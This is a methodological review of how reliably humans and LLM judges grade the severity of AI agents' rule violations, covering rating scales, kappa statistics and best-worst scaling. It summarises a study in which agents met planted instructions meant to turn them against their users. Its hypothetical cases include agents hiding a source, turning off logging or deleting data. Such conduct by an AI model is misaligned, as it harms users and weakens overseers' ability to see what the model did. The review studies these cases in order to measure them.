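Comparing the two kinds of event partly avoids this problem. The observers, training and order were the same for both, yet the ICC rose only where the diagnosis had its own table, which suggests that the concrete definitions made the difference. However, exact agreement rose by about seven percentage points for both kinds. The ICCs moved in opposite directions largely because observers using the general table were more often two grades apart in the second phase. Concrete definitions may therefore do more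 to prevent wide disagreements than to produce exact matches, although 34 events are too few to be sure.

The results also varied by hospital. The ICC rose in the American and Canadian units, barely changed in Japan and fell in Belgium, where it had started unusually high. The American unit, which improved most, was the only one whose observers were research nurses rather than neonatologists. The scale's original version is in English, and only the two North American units were English-speaking.

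Lewis, Terrin and colleagues (2021) had earlier tested the scale without comparing it with another, in *Inter-rater reliability of the neonatal adverse event severity scale*. They emailed it to 12 reviewers, who graded 60 events from the paper forms of a drug trial. Four reviewers graded each event, and the ICC was 0.63. All four gave the same grade to only 11 of the 60 events.

Steady differences in strictness accounted for 3% of the variation in these grades, while 34% came from disagreements about particular events and from error. Making strict reviewers more lenient would therefore have barely reduced the disagreement. The 34% could include differences like those between C and D, which better examples would remove. Lewis and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the forms, which often left out facts needed to apply the scale, such as what treatment the baby needed. Reviewers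 can't reliably apply a definition, however well written, when the record lacks those facts. A record of an agent's run has the same fault if it shows that the agent deleted a file but not whether a backup existed.

### Examples on the form and training in a room

Psychologists who study job appraisals have worked on this problem for decades. Behaviourally anchored rating scales attach an example of conduct to particular points. In frame-of-reference training, raters practise on sample cases and learn which rating each deserves, so that they share one standard.

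*Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology* (Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which 151 students watched two videos of a manager meeting an employee and rated each manager on five qualities, such as decisiveness. The students were randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first group used a form with examples of effective and ineffective behaviour, although the examples weren't tied to particular scale points. The second used a plain form and had 45 minutes of frame-of-reference training, in which they rated a practice video, compared their ratings on a blackboard, and heard from the trainer what the right ratings were and why. The third used the plain form and watched a general video about appraisals.

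The team compared everyone's ratings with scores that three trained assessors had agreed on. In comparisons with the third group, printed examples accounted for 18% of the variation in accuracy and training for 19% (partial eta squared of 0.18 and 0.19). The two methods didn't differ significantly overall, so printing examples on a form may be nearly as good as training and is much cheaper.

Two of the accuracy measures bear on how examples work:

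| | Printed examples | Training | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Distance from the experts' overall average (lower is better)** | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| **Match with the experts' pattern of high and low ratings (higher is better)** | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.62 |

Examples improved the first measure, which reflects strictness, by about a third of a standard deviation, and the second by about 0.8. If the examples had only moved thresholds, they should mainly have improved the first measure. Because the second measure is based on correlations, the examples must have changed which behaviour raters considered better or worse. Training improved both measures by about two thirds of a standard deviation.

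The second measure can exceed 1 because the team transformed the correlations. If it used the standard transformation, the three averages correspond to correlations with the experts of about 0.77, 0.73 and 0.55. If raters' remaining errors were unrelated, two people using printed examples would correlate with each other at about 0.6, compared with 0.3 for two people with neither examples nor training. That would be a large gain in agreement, but the estimate comes from students judging two short videos, and the experiment didn't directly measure agreement between raters.

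*Rater training revisited*, a meta-analysis by Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), confirms that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate. Training improved some kinds of accuracy more than others, and this same correlation measure was among the most improved. However, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or none before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying, and found no significant effect. Surgeons may already share a standard for a good knot, or the trial may have been too small to detect a moderate benefit.

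### Correcting grades with vignettes

A team can ask annotators to grade sample cases and use their answers to correct their other grades, instead of telling them what grade each sample deserves. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) developed this method for surveys in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. They asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The respondents also answered this question about five imaginary characters, each described in a short vignette. All five characters lack clean drinking water. One is backing an opposition candidate who is about to win, while another can't vote and "suffers in silence".

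The raw answers suggested that people in China had more say than people in Mexico, where voters had recently voted out the ruling party in a free election. Comparing each person's self-rating with that person's ratings of the characters reversed the result. In China, 40% of respondents rated their own influence below that of the character who suffered in silence.

The simplest version of the correction replaces each answer with its position among that person's vignette answers. With J vignettes there are 2J + 1 positions: below the lowest vignette, equal to it, between it and the next one, and so on. Suppose one annotator always grades severity one step higher than another. The lower grader gives two sample violations a 2 and a 4, and the higher grader gives them a 3 and a 5. If they then give a new trajectory a 3 and a 4 respectively, both have placed it between the samples, so their corrected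 grades match.

On a short scale, this method can also create disagreement. Suppose C and D grade two sample violations with a badness of 2.5 and 4.5. C gives them a 1 and a 2, and D gives them a 2 and a 3. Both then give a 2 to a violation with a badness of 3.5. The correction turns this agreement into disagreement, because 2 is C's grade for the worse sample but D's grade for the milder one. King and colleagues also offer a statistical model that estimates each person's thresholds and allows for random error, which suits short scales better. It is also cheaper because it needs vignette answers from only some respondents.

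The method depends on people using the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for the real question, which should be easier for annotators than for people rating their own lives. It also depends on people understanding each vignette in the same way, apart from random error. The two readers of the private-file case wouldn't meet this second condition if one saw a vignette as a story about harm and the other saw it as one about concealment. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* reports that people told levels of health apart better when the vignettes were pictures, but that differences in interpretation between groups remained a problem.

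### Whose ranking the annotators learn

Anchors may create agreement simply by imposing their designer's ranking. The training experiments give this objection some support. Gorman and Rentsch (2009), in *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy*, found that training brought raters' mental picture of good performance closer to an expert reference. Suppose a team adds an example to its guide, graded 2, in which an agent copies one number from a private file and conceals the source. The two readers of the private-file case will now both give a 2, even if one still thinks the act trivial and the other thinks it serious.

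Whether this is a fault depends on what the grades are for. Röttger and colleagues separate prescriptive annotation, in which everyone applies one written view, from descriptive annotation, which records people's own views. A social media company applying its content policy needs prescriptive annotation, as does a developer that holds back any model that commits a grade-3 violation, because that decision shouldn't depend on who read the run. Disagreement then means that someone misapplied the rules or that the rules are inadequate, and the team can act on either. A researcher who wants to know how seriously the public takes concealment by an agent needs descriptive annotation, and showing annotators an example with a fixed grade would make the data useless for that purpose.

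Röttger and colleagues warn against asking annotators both to apply a policy and to give their own opinions, since the resulting labels are neither a consistent application of the policy nor a proper survey of opinion. The crowd workers who re-annotated the Jiminy Cricket games received roughly this mix of instructions. They were given an example for every degree of severity and told that no answer was wrong. Their low agreement is therefore weak evidence that examples don't improve agreement.

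Even where a team is right to impose a standard, high agreement doesn't make the standard good. Salaets and colleagues point out that two doctors who trained and work together may share an intuition that people with a different background would reject. If the team publishes its written guidelines, outsiders can at least see the standard and argue with it.

### Badly chosen examples and cases that fit none

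An accurate example can still mislead if it is unrepresentative. Murphy and Constans (1987), in *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating*, had 180 people watch videotaped lectures and rate them. The rating scales contained examples of good or bad teaching that occurred on the tapes but weren't typical of the lecturer. Ratings moved towards the examples whether people read the scale before or after watching, so the examples probably distorted people's memory or judgement rather than what they noticed. Two follow-up studies in *Bias in Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales* found no sign that the bias spread to ratings of other qualities.

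The same could happen with a long agent run. If the example for grade 3 is an agent that turns off logging, annotators may give a 3 to any run in which logging stops for a moment, even if the rest of the run is harmless. Reading the trajectory before the guide wouldn't prevent this. An agreement figure wouldn't reveal it either, because annotators who rely on the same bad example will tend to make the same mistake.

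Examples also leave gaps between them. If a guide gives one example of a grade 1 violation and a worse example of a grade 2 violation, annotators can put the threshold anywhere between the two. If two annotators each pick a threshold at random in that gap, and cases are evenly spread across it, they will disagree on about a third of those cases on average. Guides tend to use clear cases because they are easier to explain, but examples closer to the boundary narrow the gap, as long as annotators can tell them apart.

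Some cases fit several definitions or none. In the study by Lewis and colleagues, 10 of the 12 reviewers used a table other than the one the team expected at least once. For example, pneumonia had no table of its own, and some reviewers graded it with a table for sepsis instead of the general one. The ICC was 0.63 for events where all four reviewers used the same table and 0.56 for the others, but with so few events this gap could be due to chance. When signs conflict, the neonatal scale's general table requires reviewers to report the highest grade that any of them supports. A similar rule would help with the private-file case, where the small harm and the concealment support different grades.

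Röttger and colleagues accept that no guideline can cover every case, so annotators must sometimes use their own judgment. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each item along with its label, because the connection between the two is otherwise lost. For severity, this record would help a team decide what to fix. If one reader of the private-file case cites a rule about privacy and the other a rule about deception, the team needs to decide how the two rules combine. If both cite the same rule but give severity scores of 1 and 3, the rule needs a clearer definition or a better example.

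## Effects of the number of levels, the type of scale and direct comparison

Even with good definitions, a team has to decide what form annotators' answers will take. It can offer few grades or many, leave the top of the scale open, or have annotators compare violations instead of grading them. Each choice affects both the amount of information in the answers and the measured agreement, and a change can raise one without raising the other.

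### From two levels to a hundred

Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate five aspects of the service at a shop or restaurant they had visited. They rated each aspect on 11 scales, ten with 2 to 11 levels and one that ran from 0 to 100. The order of the scales was random for each person, and 129 people repeated the exercise one to three weeks later.

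| Levels | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlation between first and second ratings** | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| **Correlation with an overall rating of the service** | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

People's repeat ratings were closest to their first ratings on scales with 7 to 10 levels. The second row shows a similar rise, but none of its differences is statistically significant. People found the shortest scales the quickest to use, but they rated the two-level scale an average of 18 out of 100 for how well it let them express their feelings, compared with 76 for the ten-level scale.

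This is evidence that people agree with their own earlier ratings, but it doesn't show that they agree with one another. Annotators C and D, who have different thresholds but perceive badness without error, would each repeat their own grades perfectly and still disagree with each other. The earlier studies of agreement between people that Preston and Colman cite had mixed results. A. W. Bendig found in the 1950s that agreement was about the same with three, five, seven or nine levels and lower with 11. In a 1985 simulation by Domenic Cicchetti and colleagues, agreement rose as the number of levels increased from two to seven and hardly changed after that, even with 100 levels.

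Part of any such rise can come from the coefficient. Brenner and Kliebsch (1996), in *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories*, show that quadratic kappa should rise with the number of levels under a broad range of conditions, while linear kappa is less sensitive. The threshold model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose again that two annotators' sensed badness correlates at 0.80 and that each sorts the trajectories into equally large groups:

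| Levels | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Quadratic kappa between the annotators** | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| **Correlation of a grade with the annotator's own sensed badness** | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Annotators don't judge any better with seven levels than with two. The severity they perceive correlates at 0.80 throughout, and quadratic kappa approaches 0.79 however many levels they use. But the second row shows a real gain in information, because a finer scale loses less of what the annotator perceived. Unweighted kappa falls as levels are added, which would give the opposite impression.

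A team can check whether a finer scale has improved judgment by merging its levels into the coarser ones, then calculating the same agreement coefficient for the merged grades and for grades that annotators gave on the coarse scale. If the merged grades agree no better, the extra levels haven't made annotators more consistent. The extra levels may still be worth having if the finer grades better predict a second panel's average.

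When a scale has an odd number of levels, quadratic kappa can also stay the same while exact agreement rises. In *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa*, Warrens (2012) gives an example in which two raters grade 29 items on a three-level scale and agree exactly on 45% of them. Adding 71 items that both raters put in the middle level raises exact agreement to 84% and linear kappa from 0.34 to 0.54, but quadratic kappa stays at 0.50 because the extra items reduce observed and expected disagreement by the same factor. On a three-level scale, this happens whenever one rater uses the lowest and highest levels equally often, which could easily be true of violations graded 1 to 3. Warrens recommends linear kappa for summarizing agreement on an ordered scale in a single figure.

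For grading agents, these results favour more than three levels if the team will average the grades over many runs, and give little reason to use more than about seven. However, they come mostly from simple ratings with labels only at the two ends. Each extra level on a severity scale needs its own definition and preferably an anchor example, so a seven-level scale with only two levels defined could easily do worse than a three-level scale with all of them defined.

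### Outrage, punishment and dollars

A scale can also have no upper limit. Juries in the United States use such a scale when they set punitive damages, the money a wrongdoer must pay as punishment in addition to compensation. Harvard Law School's *Punitive Damages How Juries Decide* describes two identical cases against the car maker BMW, argued before the same judge in Alabama. One jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded none.

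Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, tested whether such gaps come from different moral views or from the use of money to express them. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) describes the experiment more fully. The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of a Texas county and gave each person ten cases in which a customer had sued a company over an injury. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was and another rated how severely to punish it, both on a scale from 0 to 6, while a third set the punitive damages in dollars.

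The instructions said that each customer had already won $200,000 in compensation. Because liability was settled, the experiment comes closer than most studies of harmful text to testing severity among agreed violations.

The cases had 28 versions in all. For each version, the researchers drew 12 people's answers at random and took the median as the verdict of a simulated jury. They then drew new juries and correlated the two sets of 28 verdicts:

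| Answer | Juries of 12 | Juries of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **Outrage, 0–6** | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| **Punishment, 0–6** | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| **Damages in dollars** | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Sunstein and colleagues conclude that people's moral judgments in these cases are "remarkably widely shared", which is true of groups but much less true of individuals. If medians behave roughly like averages, the correlations of 0.87 and 0.89 between juries of 12 imply correlations of only about 0.36 and 0.40 between two individuals. The same calculation gives 0.94 and 0.95 for juries of 30, close to what the team found. The cases also varied widely, with average punishment ratings from below 0.5 to above 5, which makes any correlation higher. An agent's violations might vary much less, and usually only one or two annotators grade them.

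#### A scale without a shared unit

The team explains the erratic awards by drawing on experiments in which people assign numbers to the brightness of lights or the loudness of sounds. If the scale has no upper limit, people need a modulus, a reference item with a fixed number, to know what the other numbers mean, and without one each person invents their own unit.

Suppose two annotators rate severity in points with no upper limit. One gives 10 points to reading a colleague's private notes and 500 to deleting a customer database, and the other gives 2 and 100. Both think the deletion is 50 times as bad, yet their numbers for each violation differ by a factor of five. If the team tells them that reading the notes counts as 10, both will give the deletion 500.

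If the same two people grade every violation, the team can also correct for differences in their units afterwards by dividing each person's points by that person's average. This wasn't possible with the simulated juries because a new set of 12 people judged each case, so differences in units looked like random variation between cases. The same would happen if a team gave each trajectory to whichever annotator was free and asked for an estimate of the harm in dollars.

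The choice of statistic may also explain part of the gap between 0.87 and 0.42, because a few enormous awards can dominate a correlation in dollars. Sunstein and colleagues agree with earlier research that the logarithms of real awards are fairly predictable, but reply that companies have to pay in dollars, not log dollars. That reply is fair for courts, but a team that only wants to know whether annotators rank violations alike should use logarithms or ranks before deciding that open-ended scores have failed.

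A team can still get dollar figures from a bounded scale. Sunstein and colleagues converted their juries' punishment ratings into dollars with two formulas based on everyone's answers, one for medium-sized companies and one for large ones. For 25 of the 28 versions, the converted ratings came closer to the public's median award than the awards of juries that had set dollar amounts directly. The dollar juries' median error was more than twice as large. A developer could likewise collect grades from 0 to 6 and assign a cost to each grade itself, instead of leaving that decision to every annotator.

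Some of the agreement on bounded scales comes from limiting what annotators can express. On a scale that ends at 6, an annotator who thinks one violation is 100 times worse than another may have to rate them 6 and 5, and two disasters of very different size may both get a 6. If a violation causes a measurable loss, annotators can record the loss in its existing unit, such as the $4,000 an agent refunded to the wrong customer.

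Group discussion can change the grade even on a bounded scale. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) describes a later study in which about 3,000 people first gave a punishment rating from 0 to 8 and then agreed on one in groups of six. Discussion moved groups that favoured severe punishment above the median of their members' initial ratings and groups that favoured mild punishment below it. When the verdicts were in dollars, 27% were at least as high as the highest amount any group member had initially chosen. Annotators who settle disagreements by discussion may therefore produce more extreme severity grades than the median of their independent grades, so a team shouldn't mix discussed and independent grades in one data set.

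### Choosing the worst and the mildest of four

The punitive damages experiment also showed that comparison helps people separate serious cases from mild ones. Everyone judged one case alone before seeing the other nine, and people tended to put a case nearer the middle of the scale when they saw it alone. In best-worst scaling, annotators only make comparisons.

The method presents items in small sets, usually of four. For severity, a set might contain these violations:

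- The agent deletes a customer database.
- The agent copies a number from a colleague's private notes and hides the source.
- The agent emails an internal report to the wrong colleague.
- The agent skips a required log entry.

The annotator picks the worst and the mildest of the four violations, say the deletion and the skipped log entry. Those two choices determine the order of five of the six possible pairs. The deletion is worse than each of the other three, and the private-notes and email violations are both worse than the skipped entry. Only the order of the private-notes and email violations remains unknown.

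Other sets, drawn at random, put each violation in new company. Its score is then:

score = (times chosen as worst − times chosen as mildest) / times shown

If the private-notes violation appears in eight sets and an annotator picks it as worst in three and mildest in one, its score is (3 − 1)/8 = 0.25. Scores run from −1 to 1. With 100 violations, comparing every pair would take 4,950 judgments, but *You are an expert annotator* (2024) cites evidence that 150 to 200 sets of four are enough for reliable results. The paper uses this method for automatic annotation.

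Annotators C and D would give identical answers in every set, because they rank violations in the same order and don't have to grade them. The two readers of the private-file case would still disagree. One might pick it as the mildest in a set and the other as the worst.

#### A test against a rating scale

In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) compared the two methods on 3,207 English words and short phrases. For the rating scale, 20 crowd workers rated how positive or negative each term was on nine levels, with example words for the middle and both ends. For best-worst scaling, ten workers judged each of 6,414 sets of four terms, so both methods used the same number of annotations. The researchers then split each method's annotations randomly in half, used each half to score all the terms, and correlated the two sets of scores.

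| Terms | Best-worst scaling | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|
| **All 3,207** | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| **Single words** | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| **Phrases with a modal verb, such as "might"** | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| **Negative phrases with a negator** | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| **Positive phrases with a negator, such as "nothing wrong"** | 0.79 | 0.17 |

The overall difference is small, but best-worst scaling did far better on the hardest groups of phrases. Scores in these groups span a narrow range, which lowers the correlation for both methods, so the narrow range alone can't explain the gap. Another weakness of the rating scale is that when the same worker rated a term twice, the second rating differed from the first 37% of the time.

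The design favours best-worst scaling in one respect, because both halves contained the same sets of four. A term that happened to appear with unusually negative companions would score too high in both halves, which would make them agree more. This can't happen when terms are rated singly. With eight sets per term the effect is probably modest, but a stricter test would use new sets for the second half. Higher reliability also doesn't show that a method is more accurate. On positive phrases with a negator, the two methods' scores had a correlation of −0.05, and there are no true scores to check them against.

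Each best-worst annotation takes more reading than a rating, which could decide which method is better for agents. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that best-worst scaling needed only three annotations per term to match the reliability of ten ratings. But each best-worst annotation involves reading four items, so three per term means 12 readings, compared with ten for the rating scale. The extra reading hardly matters with single words. If each item is a trajectory that takes 20 minutes to read, best-worst scaling loses its advantage unless annotators remember runs they have already read or compare short summaries, which can leave out the facts that determine severity.

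#### Offensive comments without a zero

In *Ruddit*, Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) applied best-worst scaling to 6,000 Reddit comments. Workers picked the most and least offensive comments in each set of four. Each comment appeared in eight sets, and six workers judged each set, giving 48 judgments per comment. Scores from random halves of the judgments correlated at 0.88.

This figure can't be compared with a kappa for presence because it describes scores that each combine about 24 judgments. It resembles an averaged ICC and would be much lower for one annotator. Hada and colleagues also argue that ordinary agreement measures don't suit the method. When two comments are about equally offensive, annotators should split over which is worse. This disagreement is useful because it gives the comments similar scores, but it would lower kappa.

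Ruddit's scores run from −1 for the most supportive comment to 1 for the most offensive, but no point on the scale marks where offensiveness begins. When the team divided the range into five equal parts, supportive comments dominated the lowest part and neutral ones the middle, and comments became more offensive above that. The team presents it as an advantage that users can choose their own thresholds. However, each user still has to decide what counts as offensive, which is the presence judgment that the method left out.

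The lack of a zero point in direct comparison is a bigger problem with agents, because most of their runs may be harmless. If 90% of trajectories contain no violation, about 66% of random sets of four will contain none. Annotators must still pick the worst trajectory in each of these sets, and their choices will be close to arbitrary.

Best-worst scores also can't show whether a batch is mild or serious overall. Every judgment adds one "worst" and one "mildest", so if all items appear equally often, the average score is zero. If scored separately, a new agent whose violations are all trivial would get the same average as an old agent that deleted databases. To compare the two, a team has to mix their violations in the same sets. Even then, a rule such as "hold back any model that commits a grade-3 violation" needs a fixed threshold, which the team could set by including a few reference violations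 with agreed grades.

### Asking about presence first

A team can combine the methods by asking a yes/no question about every trajectory and then grading or comparing only the violations. The usual alternative is a single scale on which zero means no violation. Both approaches give a presence label and a severity grade, which a team can analyse separately even with the single scale.

Warrens (2013) gives an example in *Weighted Kappas for 3 × 3 Tables* of 80 patients whom two raters classed as having a good recovery, moderate disability or severe disability. Kappa was 0.75 for any disability against none. On the full scale it was 0.69 without weights, 0.74 with linear weights and 0.79 with quadratic weights. Among the 34 patients whom both raters considered disabled, kappa for moderate against severe disability was 0.67, calculated from the published counts. Agreement on severity was slightly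 lower than agreement on presence, although 34 patients are too few to be confident of the difference.

For scales with a zero, Warrens also describes weights by Domenic Cicchetti that penalize an error about presence more than an equally large error about severity. Confusing "none" with "moderate" counts as 2, "moderate" with "severe" as 1, and "none" with "severe" as 3. For the 80 patients, these weights give 0.74, the same as linear weights to two decimals. They suit a team that can report only one figure.

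Such tables can't show whether the form changes people's answers, though there are reasons to think it might. In the punitive damages experiment, people who saw a case alone drifted towards the middle of the scale. An unsure annotator with a scale from 0 to 5 might do the same and choose a 2, which becomes a violation if the team counts every score above zero as one. A yes/no question has no middle option. On the other hand, some annotators may use 0 on a single scale to mean "too minor to matter", whereas in the two-step form they can answer "yes, but minor".

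A two-step form that asks for severity only after a "yes" can also lose information. A and B graded 100 trajectories, and in 11 of these only one annotator saw a violation. The annotator who answered "no" gives no severity grade, so agreement on severity can be measured only on the 29 trajectories that both flagged. The team could instead ask everyone how bad the act would be if it did break the rule. That takes more time, but it shows whether annotators who disagree about a violation still agree on its severity.

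Existing agent studies don't show whether a two-step form or a single scale gives higher agreement. The crowd workers who re-annotated Jiminy Cricket used a two-step form and the *PreAct-Bench* annotators used a single scale, but the studies differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the form. A direct test would randomly assign annotators to one form or the other, give both groups the same definitions and trajectories, and compare kappa for presence and, among violations that annotators agreed occurred, for severity.

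### One overall grade or several attributes

The question "How bad was it?" can combine several others, such as how much harm the agent did, whether the harm is reversible and whether the agent concealed it. The punitive damages experiment shows that a question's wording affects which factors people consider. In some cases the researchers varied the customer's injury but not the company's conduct. A worse injury didn't change ratings of outrage, but it slightly raised ratings of punishment and increased the average award from about $728,000 to $1.17 million. Awards against a larger company were nearly twice as high as those against a medium-sized one, although company size affected neither rating.

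Scoring each attribute separately can remove disagreement about how much each one matters. Suppose two annotators perceive both harm and concealment perfectly, and the two attributes vary equally and independently. If one annotator gives harm three times the weight of concealment and the other does the opposite, their overall grades will correlate at only 0.60. If they instead score each attribute separately and the team combines the scores with a fixed formula, their overall grades will match.

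The calculation assumes that annotators perceive each attribute perfectly, which they won't. Adding up several noisy scores doesn't always produce a more reliable total. If two annotators' scores correlate at 0.50 on each of three attributes and their errors are independent, their totals correlate at 0.75 when the attributes always rise and fall together, but only at 0.50 when the attributes are unrelated. The gain in the first case comes from measuring essentially the same thing three times, so the separate scores are less informative than scores on attributes that differ.

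The developer also has to choose the formula. In the private-file case, both readers could agree on 1 for harm, 1 for reversibility and 3 for concealment. The violation would be a 3 if the formula took the highest score, but about 1.7 if it took the average. The developer would have to defend that choice openly instead of leaving each annotator to make it privately.

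## Language models as severity graders

Reading agent trajectories takes people a long time, so researchers often use LLM judges, which are language models that label or grade what another model did. "Agreement" can then mean that the judges agree with one another, with a label that a program computes from fixed rules, or with people. If three judges all give the private-file violation a 1, they agree perfectly with one another, but their grade doesn't match that of a program whose rules give any concealment a 3, and human readers could agree with either grade.

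### Grading an action by its effects

The highest agreement on severity comes from a scale based on what an agent's actions did. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) defines the scale's seven levels by whether an action is reversible, whether it affects anyone besides the user, and whether it expands privilege, for example by giving someone new access.

| Level | Worst outcome in the trajectory |
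|---|---|
| **L0** | No harmful effect |
| **L1** | The agent attempted a harmful action, but a control blocked it |
| **L2** | A reversible action that affected only the user |
| **L3** | An irreversible action that affected only the user |
| **L4** | An effect on another party or on shared data |
| **L5** | An expansion of privilege |
| **L6** | Two or more harmful actions, each worse than the last |

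The levels rank effects by kind, not by size. An agent that permanently deletes all of its user's own files gets an L3, while one that puts a single unwanted entry in an outsider's calendar gets an L4. No level covers concealment, and actions that only read data count as L0, so the private-file case would probably get an L0.

The agents did office tasks in a simulated workplace containing planted instructions meant to turn them against their users. A program graded 410 runs using their logs and a table of what each software tool can do. Three judges then graded 188 of those runs: the 94 that the program had placed above L0 and 94 harmless ones chosen at random. The judges saw the level definitions and a plain list of the agent's actions, but not the program's grades.

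| Judge | Exact matches with the program | Quadratic kappa | Average error, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 90% | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 86% | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash** | 97% | 0.97 | 0.08 |

Ordinal alpha among the three judges was 0.91. Agreement was high mostly because the judges could distinguish harmful runs from harmless ones. Of the 94 harmful runs, the program graded 79 L4, 11 L3, one L5 and three L6. A judge that identified every harmful run and graded them all L4 would match the program on 92% of runs and have a quadratic kappa of 0.98, higher than that of any of the three real judges. Its kappa on the 94 harmful runs alone would be 0, because it would give them all the same grade.

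The size of the errors also suggests that the judges' main difficulty was deciding whether a violation had occurred. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 disagreed with the program, they were off by an average of about 2.7 and 2.5 levels, far more than if they had confused adjacent levels. Most of their overrating came from false alarms, in which a judge rated a harmless action involving an outsider as L4. The even split between harmful and harmless runs also raised agreement. In the full set, 77% of runs were harmless, and if GPT-5.5 raised false alarms at the same rate there, its kappa would be roughly 0.8.

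All three judges graded every L6 run as L4. They detected the worst single action but not the escalation in the agent's actions. Only three runs were L6, so these errors lower each judge's quadratic kappa by less than 0.01, although they concern the most serious cases in the data.

Owiredu-Ashley found much higher agreement in this study than in earlier work on how fully chatbots complied with harmful requests, and suggests that the severity of an executed action is more objective to grade. That would fit the Dutch drug study, where severity often depended on laboratory values. But this sample can't test the idea well, because the harmful runs varied little and all came from one agent model. No person graded the runs, so it is also unknown whether people would rank them in the same order.

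### When judges disagree about a yes/no question

Judges can also disagree badly about presence. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judges answer yes/no questions about a chatbot's replies. One set contained 300 replies to requests for advice or decisions in regulated areas such as finance. The other contained 56 replies to requests involving more obvious harm, such as violence and crime. For the English replies, each cell gives raw agreement and then alpha:

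| Question | Regulated advice | Obvious harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Is the reply safe?** | 74%, −0.04 | 92%, 0.60 |
| **Did the chatbot refuse?** | 99.8%, 0.40 | 95%, 0.90 |
| **Did it give warnings?** | 82%, 0.13 | 81%, 0.52 |
| **Did it consider cultural cues?** | 85%, 0.19 | 54%, 0.03 |

On regulated advice, much of the disagreement about safety came from one strict judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. It labeled most replies unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other judges labeled most of them safe. If five judges always labeled replies "safe" and a sixth labeled them "unsafe" 79% of the time, raw agreement would be 74% and alpha about −0.15. A written rule on whether the chatbot may give this advice would probably remove much of the disagreement.

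The study has no severity grades, but it shows how much agreement on presence can depend on the subject. The gap between −0.04 and 0.60 is larger than most gaps between presence and severity in other studies. Comparing presence for one kind of harm with severity for another could therefore show higher agreement on either one.

Single judges weren't always consistent with themselves either. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues reworded the advice without changing its substance, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave matching safety labels 78% of the time, with an alpha of 0.34. In one case it labeled a Hindi translation unsafe because it had no warnings, but labeled the English original safe even though it had none.

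### One model grading the same websites three times

Consistency over repeated runs is the subject of Platt, Luchs and Nizamani (2025), in *Catching UX Flaws in Code*. They had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, check the code of 30 websites against ten usability guidelines in three separate sessions. For each guideline, the model recorded whether the site had a problem and graded its severity from 0 (no problem) to 4 (catastrophe). The ranges cover the three possible pairs of sessions:

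| | Problem present or not | Severity, 0–4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact matches** | 82–85% | 56–57% |
| **Kappa** | 0.47–0.53, unweighted | 0.60–0.67, weighted |

Platt and colleagues conclude that severity was more variable. The rate of exact matches supports this, but the kappas indicate higher agreement on severity. The paper doesn't state which weights it used to calculate kappa. The published distribution of grades implies an unweighted kappa of about 0.41 for severity, so the result depends on whether close but different grades count as partial agreement.

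Both severity kappas also include the zeros that the model had to give wherever it found no problem. These zeros make it possible to estimate agreement on only the problems that two sessions both found. The sessions gave the same grade to about 62% of those problems, for an unweighted kappa of roughly 0.4, compared with 0.50 for presence. This modest drop comes from one of the few matched comparisons available, but the comparison concerns websites and measures one model's consistency rather than agreement between different judges.

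Even the kappa of 0.50 for presence overstates agreement. Within a single guideline, kappa averaged only 0.25, and no guideline's average reached 0.50. Pooling the guidelines probably raised the figure because the model flagged some of them on nearly every site and others less often. An agent study that pools very different kinds of rules could inflate its kappa for presence in the same way.

The paper's Krippendorff's alpha for presence, also about zero, is almost certainly a mistake. The paper attributes the low value to the statistic being conservative, but with three nearly complete sets of yes/no labels, alpha should almost equal Fleiss' kappa, which was 0.50.

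### Yes/no and graded judgments compared with people

Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, compared both kinds of judgment with human ones in a study of sycophancy. Five people rated 73 chatbot replies, and so did a Gemini judge:

| | Pass/fail verdict | Sycophancy, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|
| **People with one another** | Kappa 0.58 | Kappa 0.21 |
| **Judge with people** | Kappa 0.78 | Rank correlation 0.23 |

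This is weaker support for the common claim than it appears, because the panel consisted of the author, three relatives and one other person. Keough treats their ratings only as a consistency check. The panel rated only nine replies as failures, and the judge missed three of them, so the 95% interval for the 0.78 runs from 0.42 to 1.00. The sample also favoured replies on which the judge's own repeated votes had differed, which would tend to lower agreement on the graded scores. The 0.21 seems to be an unweighted kappa.

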